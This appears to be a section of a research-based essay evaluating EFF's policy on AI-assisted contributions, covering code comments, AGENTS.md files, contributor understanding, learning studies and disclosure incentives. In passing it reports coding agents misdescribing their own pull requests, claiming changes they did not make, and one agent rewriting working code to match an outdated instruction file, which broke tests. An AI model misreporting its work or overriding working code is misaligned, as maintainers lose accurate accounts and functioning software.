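Palisadoes' *AI Use Policy*, which covers a group of open source projects, gives more of the reasoning. Palisadoes asks contributors to explain "the why behind your changes" in a pull request's description and not to have an LLM generate the description from the code, because the LLM would only repeat what reviewers can already see. Palisadoes also warns that an LLM asked for code comments will probably explain what is already clear. Its rule is still less strict than EFF's, since it allows LLM-written comments if the contributor gives the LLM a specific request, tells it to be brief and edits the result carefully.

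### A seven-minute wait

Suppose the volunteer with the small website uses a coding agent to write a function for Certbot that makes a second attempt when a certificate renewal fails:

```python
def renew_with_retry(renew):
    if renew():
        return True
    time.sleep(420)
    return renew()
```

The function tries to renew the certificate and stops if that works. Otherwise it waits 420 seconds, or seven minutes, and tries once more. Any of these comments could go above the line with the wait:

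- "Wait 420 seconds before trying again."
- "Wait so that repeated attempts don't exceed Let's Encrypt's rate limit."
- "Some hosts take sites offline for up to six minutes during a nightly backup, and Let's Encrypt can't check a site that is down."

The first comment restates the code. The second gives an invented reason that would convince many programmers, because Let's Encrypt does limit failed attempts. The third gives the true reason, which the volunteer learned from the hosting company.

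The difference matters when somebody edits the function two years later. A maintainer who believed the comment about rate limits might work out that a single retry wouldn't reach the limit, and sensibly cut the wait to ten seconds. Both attempts would then run during the backup, and renewals on those hosts would fail. A maintainer who read the third comment would know to leave the wait alone, or to lengthen it if the backups got slower.

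### Reasons that the code doesn't show

The five lines don't mention a backup, so even a very good reader couldn't find the reason there. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) describes an experiment on a similar gap between code and intention. Coding agents had to extend programs in which all six existing examples followed one convention, but the intended convention was now the opposite. Without guidance, none of 60 runs adopted the intended convention. With a code example alone, 38 of 60 did, and with a written rule, 59 of 60 did. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol, so the problem isn't limited to old models. The tests didn't show which convention was intended either, since 238 of the 240 runs in the experiment passed them.

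Developers seem to want code changes explained. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) combined developers' views with an analysis of 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects. Developers valued explanations of a change's purpose and code because these preserve the change's rationale and history.

People seldom write such reasons in comments. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, searched everything written about 63 commits from five Java projects, including issues, reviews and code comments. The commits date from 2021 or earlier, before LLMs wrote much code. They found the goal of the change stated for 61 commits, but the reason it was necessary for only 34. Nine commits had a record of the alternatives that developers had considered, and none had a record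 of the constraints they had worked under. The researchers grouped the code comments into 68 sets, only three of which contained any rationale.

EFF's rule doesn't fix this because it specifies who writes a comment but not what the comment should contain, so a volunteer who types "Wait 420 seconds before trying again" has complied.

The rule also doesn't clearly cover pull request descriptions, one of the places where people give reasons. Sun and colleagues found 253 sentences of rationale, 92 of them in pull requests, more than in any other source. Commit messages came second with 80, but most of those sentences described the goal, and only ten of the 63 commits had a message that explained the need. If EFF wants to preserve reasons, this gap may matter more than the rule's omission of the word "documentation".

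Many comments aren't meant to give reasons. A docstring mostly describes what a function does, and LLMs are good at that. In *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2025), six LLMs each wrote one-sentence descriptions of 4,985 Java methods. A separate program, trained to detect mismatches between comments and code, flagged 15.05% of the original human-written comments but only 0.52% of those by GPT-4 Turbo. Thirty-six students then rated comments on a sample of 357 methods without knowing who had written the comments. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 Turbo's comments scored 4.02 for consistency with the code and 3.96 for usefulness, compared with 3.35 and 3.67 for the human-written ones.

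*LLMCup* (2025) reports a similar result for comments updated after a code change. Seven graduate students compared 100 pairs of comments in which the LLM's version differed from the developer's. They rated the LLM's higher for consistency, 4.14 to 3.81, and found the two almost equally helpful.

GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and current models are presumably even better at this task. But the task rewards comments that restate the code. An LLM given the finished code will naturally write a comment that matches it, while a person's comment may have gone out of date as the code changed. "Wait 420 seconds before trying again" would score very well, while the comment about backups might score badly because nothing in the code corresponds to it.

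These results support the objection to EFF's rule that AI-written documentation may be better than none. Small teams leave many functions undocumented, and an accurate description of what a function takes in and returns is useful even if it doesn't give the reasons behind the code. PROJ's more permissive rule seems better for reference material. EFF's rule excludes LLM-written docstrings, the type of LLM-written documentation with the strongest evidence in its favor.

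### Explanations written after the fact

An LLM given only the five lines can answer a question about the wait either by describing the line or by drawing on what programmers usually intend when they write one like it. The second approach leads to the comment about rate limits.

*Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) found this kind of mistake in a different task, in which three LLMs linked passages of documentation to the code they described. On average, 39.3% of their errors came from assumptions based on general programming knowledge, the most common cause. For instance, the models linked passages to methods that one would expect to exist but that the project didn't have. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, but the finding shows how an LLM can arrive at a reason that is sensible in general but wrong for the project.

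An LLM can also make mistakes when it has the relevant text. In an exploratory sample of 80 LLM-written summaries, *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) found that about 47.9% were missing information and 12.3% contained fabricated content.

But a coding agent that documents its own code may have information that an outsider asked about the code later would lack. The volunteer might have typed only "renewals fail at night, please fix this". The agent might then have searched the server's logs, found that the site went down for six minutes every night, and therefore made the code wait seven minutes before retrying. The agent's draft comment would contain this reason, which the volunteer might not know. If the volunteer deletes the draft to comply with EFF's rule and writes "wait before retrying", the project loses the information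 that the rule should protect.

Agents' descriptions of their own work are seldom seriously wrong. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch in 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In a smaller set of 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly mismatched, the most common fault was claiming a change that the agent hadn't made (45.4%). Another 22.0% understated how much had changed.

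The 1.7% is probably too low. Gong and colleagues used an automatic score based on whether the description's length suited the amount of code, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. On 600 pull requests that people had labeled, the score caught only about 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the ones it flagged were false positives. It also could not detect an invented reason, such as attributing the seven-minute wait to rate limits.

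Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. This may not mean that the descriptions misled anybody, because more than half of the mismatches came from Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. The researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that many of these pull requests were unfinished. The study had no human-written group for comparison, and its agents date from 2025 or earlier.

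*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual commits better than people did, while people were better at summarizing a whole pull request. This fits poorly with EFF's current policy, which reserves commit descriptions for people but doesn't clearly reserve pull request summaries. However, one of the study's measures compared each commit message with a message that another model had generated from the changed lines alone. Like the tests of code comments, it measured how well a writer described the change, not how well they explained it.

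The objection about the agent's knowledge is a good one, but it doesn't defeat the rule, because the volunteer can still ask the agent why it chose seven minutes, check the logs and write down the answer. This takes a few minutes and also tests whether the agent's account is true, since the agent may have copied the number from similar code and added the explanation about backups afterwards. The rule does harm mainly when the volunteer doesn't ask, which already breaks EFF's separate requirement to understand the change.

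Another reply is that nobody needs to put the reason in a comment, because current models can read a project's entire history. Sun and colleagues built a tool called Argus that collects the discussions linked to a commit, picks out sentences about the goal, the need and the alternatives, and summarizes them. On 50 commits not used to develop it, Argus found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, although only 51.4% of the sentences it selected were relevant. People rated its summaries as accurate, and twelve Java programmers found them useful for understanding unfamiliar changes.

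Argus ran on o4-mini, a model from 2025. When the researchers also tried GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the accuracy of the selection varied with the model, so a current one might well choose more precisely. But no model can recover a reason that nobody recorded, and 29 of the 63 commits in the study had no stated need anywhere in the text the researchers examined. An LLM could probably find the explanation for the nightly backup years later if the volunteer described it in the original issue, but not if the hosting company explained it over the phone.

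### Instruction files by people and by LLMs

Instruction files for coding agents allow a more direct comparison of human-written and LLM-written explanations. Many projects now have one, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, similar to the file proposed for Rayhunter. It may describe how the project is organized, which commands to run and which conventions to follow. Some developers write these files themselves and others have an LLM generate them, so researchers can measure which kind helps an agent more.

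In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had added such a file. The agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with an LLM-generated file and with no file. Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the LLM-generated files lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was (p = 0.038). On 300 further tasks from well-known projects, LLM-generated files again made no significant difference.

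The generated files increased costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%. Agents followed the instructions in both, which led them to run more tests and read more files. They didn't find the relevant code any faster, even though nearly all the generated files from three of the four models included an overview of the project. An overview that an LLM writes from the code restates what the next agent can read for itself, much like the comment about waiting 420 seconds. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend that human-written files contain only what the agent needs and can't already find in the project's README.

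The agents in this study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and a small Qwen3 model, all about a year old or more. Newer models may write better files, although the study found no consistent improvement when a stronger model wrote the file for a weaker one. Newer models may also need a file less.

The gap is larger in tests of "skills", written guides to particular kinds of work. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that curated guides raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.6 percentage points across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports that in a version of the benchmark with 86 tasks and seven combinations, guides that the models wrote for themselves lowered success rates by 1.3 points. The tasks came from fields such as health care, finance and manufacturing, where a good guide can supply a procedure that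 the agent couldn't have worked out from the files it had. Even so, guides made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks, with the largest drop on tasks that the model already did well without help.

Other studies make the benefits look less certain. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents on three Python projects and detected no gain in correctness from real instruction files, though it could only rule out gains larger than about 10 to 15 points. One way of supplying the files did reduce wasted test runs. Studies also disagree about the effect on efficiency. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites research that associates an AGENTS.md file with 28.6% shorter running times and 16.6% less text for the model to process.

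These comparisons support a rule that a person must supply the reason, but they give much less support to the stricter rule that the person must write the sentence. In each case the human-written file could include knowledge from outside the project's code, while the LLM had to work from the task or the code. The comparisons therefore can't separate the effect of who wrote the file from the effect of what the writer knew. If the volunteer told an LLM about the nightly backup, it could write the third comment well, and perhaps more clearly.

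### Mistakes that no test catches

A test of the retry function would normally replace the seven-minute wait with a fake one to avoid adding seven minutes to every test run. It would check that the function tries a second time after a failure. The test would pass whether the wait was 420 seconds or ten, and whichever of the three comments the code had.

A reviewer could still notice a wrong comment, but people aren't very good at this kind of comparison. In an experiment reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers read short functions together with LLM-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

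Some assertions came with a comment in plain English. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Participants whose comments left out a condition were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for participants who had no comment, and they felt more confident (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale of zero to five). Their lower accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with participants who had exact comments.

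The comments came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would presumably leave out fewer conditions. The models' age matters less than usual because the researchers deliberately chose faulty comments to measure their effect on readers. The comments described what an assertion checked, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a false reason for the code. It does suggest that an incomplete explanation can be worse than none, which weakens the case for unchecked AI documentation.

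Coding agents don't seem to check code against its documentation. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 sessions in which developers worked with agents, and found no case where an agent explicitly used documentation to check whether code was right. Agents were also less likely than usual to run tests right after reading documentation. Gao and Chen studied documentation in separate files and couldn't observe how agents used docstrings.

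Agents nevertheless write a good deal of documentation. Gao and Chen found that 41.5% of 33,097 pull requests by agents changed documentation. In those with several commits that changed both code and documentation, the code came first 4.7 times as often as the documentation. Much of this text therefore explains code that already exists, as the rate-limit comment does.

A wrong explanation may also do more damage than it used to, because coding agents now act on what they read. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the working code used another. They had Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs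 but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

In a sense, then, agents do now run wrong explanations, but the result may not extend to ordinary comments. Agent software presents an instruction file to the model as a set of orders, while comments arrive with the rest of the code, which developers train models to treat as less authoritative. Xu and Wu also remedied the problem by adding a sentence to the user's own settings that gave existing code priority over documentation. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices and passed every test.

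A person's comment is no easier to test than an LLM's. People also write incorrect comments, and they fail to update correct ones when the code changes. The mismatch detector used by Yang and colleagues flagged about 15% of the human-written comments. The lack of a test is a reason to care about who checked a comment and whether anybody will maintain it, but it isn't by itself a reason to prefer a human author.

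Documentation problems also make up a small share of the reported problems with AI-written code. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), which draws on repository histories, conversations with AI tools and interviews with developers, classed 3.6% of the problems it collected as documentation problems and 24.8% as errors that stop code from building or that automatic checks detect. The comparison probably understates the documentation problems. Developers notice quickly when a program won't build, but the false comment about rate limits may stay in Certbot for years before someone relies on it.

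### Writing as evidence of understanding

Palisadoes tells contributors never to answer a question about a change with "I'm not sure. The AI did it." A comment in the contributor's own words could give a maintainer some assurance that the contributor understands the change before the question comes up. It would be hard to write the sentence about nightly backups without knowing about them. But anyone who can read the line of code could write "Wait 420 seconds before trying again", so the assurance depends more on the comment's content than on who typed it.

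Approving an LLM's comment gives weaker assurance. In the experiment that Kaufman and colleagues report, participants' confidence had no significant relationship to whether they were right. A volunteer who finds the comment about rate limits convincing and approves it may sincerely believe that they understand the function. If they had to write the comment from scratch, they might notice that they don't know why the wait is seven minutes rather than one. This seems to be the best argument for EFF's stricter rule, because it gives a reason for the person to write the sentence as well as supply the facts. Experiments on learning could test whether people understand code better when they do more of the work themselves.

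However, a volunteer can easily fake a written comment that is meant to show the maintainer they understand the code. They can ask an LLM why the function waits and put the answer about rate limits into their own words. The comment is then human-written by almost any definition but still false. The maintainer may also wrongly doubt a volunteer who understands the backup problem completely but explains it badly in English.

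A maintainer learns more from a follow-up question, such as "Would one minute be enough?" The volunteer who knows about the backups can answer immediately, but someone who has only paraphrased the LLM would have to ask it again, which EFF's ban on AI-written replies is meant to discourage.

Unlike EFF, Palisadoes also accepts that a contributor may not fully understand some parts of AI-generated code, and asks them to point those parts out so that reviewers can use their own knowledge of the project. The volunteer could write, "The agent chose seven minutes. It works on my server, but I don't know why a shorter wait fails." That admission could help a maintainer more than a confident sentence about rate limits would. EFF requires contributors to have "thoroughly understood" everything they submit, so a volunteer who wrote the same note there would be admitting to a breach of the policy.

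## What it means for a contributor to understand the code

Since February, EFF has asked that contributions be "thoroughly understood, reviewed, and tested" by the people who send them. It has never defined understanding. One way to define it is by what a person can do. Someone who understands a piece of code can:

- say what it does
- predict what it will do in a case they haven't tried
- justify its design, including why it doesn't work in some other obvious way
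- change it correctly when a reviewer asks

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. The volunteer whose coding agent wrote the retry function for Certbot might correctly say that it tries to renew a certificate, waits seven minutes after a failure and tries again. A maintainer then asks what happens if the connection drops and `renew()` raises an error instead of returning `False`. The volunteer guesses that the function still waits and tries again, but in Python an unhandled error ends the function immediately. The volunteer had tested only the case where the first attempt returned `False`.

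Another volunteer might answer that question correctly and also know that the wait is seven minutes because of the nightly backup. The maintainer points out that if 20 certificates all fail because of a wrong firewall setting, Certbot could spend 140 minutes waiting, and asks for a single wait for the whole batch. The volunteer can explain every line but doesn't know how to reorganize the code. An experienced programmer could make that change in a few minutes without knowing why the wait is seven minutes long.

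Other projects describe understanding in similar terms. FreeCAD, a free 3D design program, expects contributors to explain their design decisions and answer reviewers' questions. typescript-eslint, a tool that finds mistakes in TypeScript code, is stricter. It tells contributors to use AI only when they understand the work well enough to do it and respond to feedback without AI. This would rule out someone who can't explain a change without asking the agent again.

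The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy*, from an organization that teaches researchers to program, lists "any open questions or uncertainties" among the things contributors should be able to explain. EFF's word "thoroughly" leaves less room for doubt, but it can't sensibly mean understanding everything a change touches. For example, a contributor can make Certbot skip a blank line without knowing how encryption works. A reasonable reading is that contributors must understand every line they submit and its effects on the rest of the program.

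### The argument over poor pull requests at Rayhunter

In the Rayhunter discussion about poor AI-written pull requests, a participant who uses Claude objected that the proposed instruction file for coding agents would interfere with their own setup. The proposer suggested compromising on a short file that would only tell agents to read the contributor guide, with each person's own instructions in a separate local file. The proposer eventually accepted that reading the guide was the user's job, but still worried about the time people spent reviewing bad pull requests.

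One participant had posted a proposed position for the project as issue 868 and summarized it in the thread: "ultimately you have to understand and review what you're submitting." Someone also suggested adding a checkbox to the pull request form, but the thread contains no decision on it. A checkbox may remind honest contributors to read their code, but it can't show whether they understood it.

The thread's main complaint is that submissions didn't improve after review, so it concerns contributors' ability to change code on request. A second draft that repeats faults a reviewer has pointed out is much better evidence of what a contributor understands than a poor first draft, because a good programmer may send a rough draft to find out whether the maintainers like an idea.

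A participant in *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion on the forum of Modular, the company behind the Mojo programming language, took the opposite view from Rayhunter's Claude user. The participant argued that maintainers could improve the project's instruction files whenever they saw something a contributor's agent should have done differently, and expected this to save newcomers hours of wasted work and make review less of a burden. Better instruction files might well produce better first drafts, but they wouldn't make the contributor better able to answer questions about the code.

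### Why EFF wants contributors to learn

The argument about experience and community in EFF's current policy concerns more than the code under review. It holds only if people who use AI learn less from contributing, and if people who learn more come back and help the project.

Several projects make a similar argument but apply it mainly to beginners. Many maintainers label easy tasks as "good first issues" to give newcomers a place to start. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* forbids AI tools for these tasks because automating them "squanders the learning opportunity" and adds little to the project. The Carpentries also rejects AI-generated solutions to them. One participant in *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, a discussion about first-time contributors to a Python library for scientific computing, cited the rules of mypy, a tool that checks Python code.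 Mypy's developers are neutral about LLMs in general but discourage new contributors from using them, because they want long-term contributors who understand mypy's code.

The developers of webpack, a tool that packages code for websites, write that handing a maintainer's feedback to an LLM "doesn't help anyone grow". The Carpentries adds that before LLMs, maintainers would often review any change, because submitting one showed interest in the project. A pull request generated from a one-sentence prompt is weaker evidence of interest.

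EFF gives AI-generated code lower priority no matter who submits it. This is harder to justify when the contributor has twenty years of programming experience than when they are a beginner, although even an experienced programmer has to learn how Certbot works.

### Experiments on learning and understanding

Learning and understanding need separate evidence, because a person can fully understand one repair without gaining a skill that helps with the next, and can learn a good deal from a repair they only partly understand.

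The main evidence on learning comes from a randomized experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The researchers gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, and the first task was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half the programmers had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

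The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, though 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total. The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that solving those errors taught the group without AI how Trio works. If so, models better than the one in the study, GPT-4o from 2024, could make the problem worse by leaving users fewer errors to solve.

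In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questioned whether the study proved that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers had concluded. The study doesn't prove that AI makes them slower. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group finished about two minutes earlier on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

The quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what participants would remember a month later. Participants were also paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, while a volunteer who chose Certbot out of interest has more reason to slow down and learn. But the result wasn't limited to beginners. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

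*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to EFF's requirement by testing people on their own code. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used a coding agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered twelve questions about their code.

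The agent users produced more accurate games but scored much lower on the questions (d > 0.80, p < 0.002). Half of the questions tested memory of details such as which functions the code contained. Remembering these matters little to a volunteer who can open the file during review. Agent users also did worse on questions about what a piece of code was for. There was no reliable gap on questions about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which come closest to testing prediction.

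The students then had 20 minutes to add three features, including a reset button, without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse. The adjusted result calls for some caution because the agent had affected the quality of the first version. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. This may be the more useful result for a maintainer, because it means that a good pull request is weak evidence that its sender understands the code.

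In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) compared how 35 students, academic staff and professional developers looked for errors in three kinds of code. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an LLM, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in both written methods and in a finished version of the third, and asked each participant to find them.

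| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with an LLM | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The difference in time between the first two rows was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Memory may explain part of it, since participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own work, compared with 34.3% in the LLM-assisted code. The methods were also tiny, and a gap of nine seconds per error doesn't show what would happen with a change of 400 lines.

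An EFF volunteer usually works on a large program that other people wrote. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) tested programmers in that situation and found that GitHub Copilot improved their performance on the unfamiliar code but not their understanding of it. According to Oertel and colleagues, that study had only 15 participants, and another study, with 21, found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

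These experiments give EFF's concern a fair amount of support, especially when the AI writes most of the code, but they are small and last an hour or two. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data can't show whether AI erodes skills across a population, because usage records don't measure what people could do without it.

### People can also learn by questioning an AI

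Shen and Tamkin found large differences within their AI group. The seven participants who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI. Four who had the AI write everything averaged 39%. Another four, who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code, averaged 24% and took the longest. Only two had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they had the highest average, 86%.

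The participants chose how to use the AI, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. Balepur and colleagues' results have the same problem. Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically, but the file-by-file group also knew more about web programming at the start. Even that group scored below the average for chatbot users.

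*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) gives better evidence, because the researchers decided how the participants would work. Two groups of novices had the same LLM and the same task, but one group had to explain the AI-generated code as they worked. When both groups later had to repair the code, the group that had to explain it had a success rate 38 percentage points higher and about half the failure rate.

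EFF's claim that experience "is not being built" is therefore too broad. It fits a person who delegates the code, the pull request and the replies, which is roughly the person EFF describes. But EFF also gives lower priority to a volunteer who spends an hour questioning the agent about every line. Maintainers can't easily tell from a pull request which kind of volunteer submitted it, and the ban on AI-written replies at least pushes those who delegate everything toward asking such questions. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it probably makes no difference, since participants who did so in Shen and Tamkin's study did not score notably better than those who pasted.

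### Human contributors never understood everything

Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study missed more than a tenth of the errors planted in methods they had written themselves, usually less than two hours earlier. If "thoroughly understood" meant perfect understanding, much hand-written code would fail the requirement too. EFF also lists the requirement among its conditions for AI-assisted contributions, so read literally, it may not apply to a volunteer who copies a function by hand from a forum post.

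This is a good objection to the word "thoroughly", and the experiment supports it further. On both measures, participants' understanding of LLM-assisted code was closer to their understanding of their own code than to their understanding of code they had never seen. But people may not notice when their understanding is weaker. Of 33 participants who rated how well they understood their two programs, 18 gave both the same rating. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One of them described the process as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for their "future self", though with a contribution to Certbot it might become a problem for a maintainer instead.

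Holding both kinds of contributor to the same practical standard seems fairest. A maintainer could ask either one what happens when `renew()` raises an error, and request a change if the answer is wrong. Someone who wrote the function by hand could also fail that test.

### A fix is useful even if nobody learns from it

If Certbot fails to renew certificates on thousands of servers, the people who run those servers want a repair, whether or not writing it made its author a better programmer. LLVM's rule allows for this. It reserves good first issues for people who want to learn, and LLVM's developers give up little by this because they describe those issues as generally not urgent. EFF's policy doesn't distinguish urgent work from other work, so an urgent repair by an agent starts with the same lower priority as a cosmetic one.

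EFF's reply that it could generate the code itself doesn't apply to bugs that only a volunteer has seen. Volunteers may also save considerable time by using an LLM. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study wrote a method about ten minutes faster with the LLM and spent only about 30 seconds longer looking for errors in it, but they found fewer of those errors. In security software, one missed error can do harm that far outweighs the ten minutes saved.

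EFF's second claim, that people who learn more come back to help, remains untested. None of these experiments followed participants long enough to see whether they contributed to a project again, and EFF gives no figures on its own volunteers. A student might learn a great deal from writing one fix by hand and never return, while an experienced developer might use an agent to send a careful fix every month, learn little from it, and still be able to answer every question the maintainers ask.

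## Telling maintainers that AI was used

EFF relies on contributors to say when they have used AI. The current policy requires them to "explicitly disclose if your contribution was AI-generated or AI-assisted", which includes people who wrote most of the code themselves and had a little help from AI. The February rule seems to have been narrower. In The Register's paraphrase, which Briefly reproduces, EFF asked about contributions that "came courtesy of an LLM", which suggests generated work.

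EFF doesn't say where the disclosure should go. The pull request's description is probably the best place, because the maintainer reads it before the code. A line in a commit description is easier to miss and may disappear in a squash merge. Some coding agents also add a line crediting themselves to each commit. Read strictly, EFF's rule on commit descriptions would require a volunteer to delete that line and type the same information by hand.

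Vague rules of this kind are common. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of popular projects, reports that about half of the AI policies require disclosure. It gives the example of Meilisearch, a search engine whose developers want to know about any use of AI tools but don't specify how contributors should tell them. The developers of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, ask for the information in the pull request's description.

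EFF doesn't say how much detail it wants, so the word "AI-assisted" would satisfy its rule, but a maintainer would learn almost nothing from it. PKP, which develops software for scholarly journals, asks contributors "if and how" they used AI and gives a sample answer. In it, the contributor names the model, explains that they used it "because my SQL skills are rusty", and says that they reviewed the code and tested it locally. A maintainer who reads this knows to check the database queries first. For the retry function in Certbot, a volunteer might write: "A coding agent wrote the function and its test. I wrote the comment. I've run it on my server for a week, but only with one certificate."

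### How much help counts

Linux kernel developers argued about a similar rule in July. In the mailing-list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), one developer asked what level of assistance "crosses the bar" for disclosure and listed examples, starting with a change an LLM had written in one go. EFF sets no minimum for what counts as "AI-assisted", so its contributors face the same question.

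Autocomplete is the most trivial case. If the volunteer types `return` and the editor suggests `renew()`, an LLM may have supplied the second half of the line. Read literally, EFF's rule covers this, as the Rust Project's does. One of the proposals in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), a vote on AI by the operating system's volunteer developers, noted that people may use such tools without realizing that AI is involved. It let them judge when to disclose and advised disclosure when in doubt. A competing proposal set the threshold at a "significant portion" of the contribution. Nearly everyone would be AI-assisted if every completed word counted, so EFF would lose little by ignoring completions that only finish what the volunteer had already decided to write, as Linebender does for single lines.

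A fix that an LLM suggests and the volunteer types by hand is an easier case, and the volunteer should disclose it. If the LLM proposes the seven-minute wait, the maintainer has as much reason to question the number when the volunteer types it as when the volunteer pastes it.

It is harder to decide whether a volunteer who uses AI only to find a bug should say so. Suppose an LLM searches Certbot's code and reports that a blank line will crash the program. The volunteer reproduces the crash on their own server and then writes the fix without AI. No AI-written code reaches EFF, but the volunteer might never have made the contribution without AI. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* excludes editors and other basic tools from disclosure but lets contributors list specialized programs that analyze code, so the kernel's developers evidently thought some help of this kind was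 worth recording. They also require AI assistants to try to reproduce any non-trivial bug, because many unverified reports turn out to be wrong. An EFF maintainer therefore most needs to know whether anyone has seen the crash. The volunteer could explain all this in a sentence, but maintainers might then give a handwritten fix lower priority because it was labeled "AI-assisted".

### Honesty can cost a contributor their place in the queue

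In February, EFF justified disclosure as a way to "help us spend our time wisely". Other projects have the same purpose. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how projects govern AI contributions, cites Spec Kit, whose maintainers say that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". On this view, disclosure only helps reviewers decide where to look.

EFF's current policy also uses the information to decide what to review first. Suppose that two volunteers send in similar three-line fixes, both written by an LLM and both well tested, and only one of them discloses it:

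1. The maintainer can't tell from the code that the two fixes have the same origin.
2. The disclosed fix gets a lower priority than human-written work, and may fall further if it isn't in the team's plan.
3. The maintainer assumes that a person wrote the other fix and reviews it sooner.
4. The second volunteer is unlikely to be caught, and EFF's policy names no penalty for staying silent.
5. Next time, the first volunteer has a reason to stay silent too.

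Contributors who keep disclosing AI use will mostly be conscientious, and they probably also test their code. Careless contributors have less reason to mention AI, though they are the ones maintainers most need to know about. A maintainer who relies on disclosure could end up scrutinizing the safest AI-written code the most.

This prediction is based on incentives, and EFF has published nothing that would show whether it holds for its projects. But *To Ban or not to Ban?* lists fear of "differential treatment" among the drawbacks of marking AI use. Many projects therefore add that they don't intend to police anyone's tools. EFF can't credibly promise equal treatment while it gives human-written code priority.

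Angermann made a related objection during the GHC debate. He had called LLM-assisted work "otherwise acceptable", and Tom replied that this was exactly the point under discussion. Angermann (2026) then asked whether Tom would object even if a contributor met every requirement on disclosure, understanding, responsibility and quality. If so, he wrote, disclosure was "no longer merely about provenance", because it would identify work done in a way the project didn't consider fully acceptable.

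At GHC this was an inference about what one participant thought, but EFF says openly that it "cannot prioritize" AI-generated code in the same way. EFF has a fair defense, because a small team can accept two kinds of work and still prefer one, and EFF's stated reason is to build a community, which doesn't imply that the code is bad. But contributors who use AI still have an incentive not to say so.

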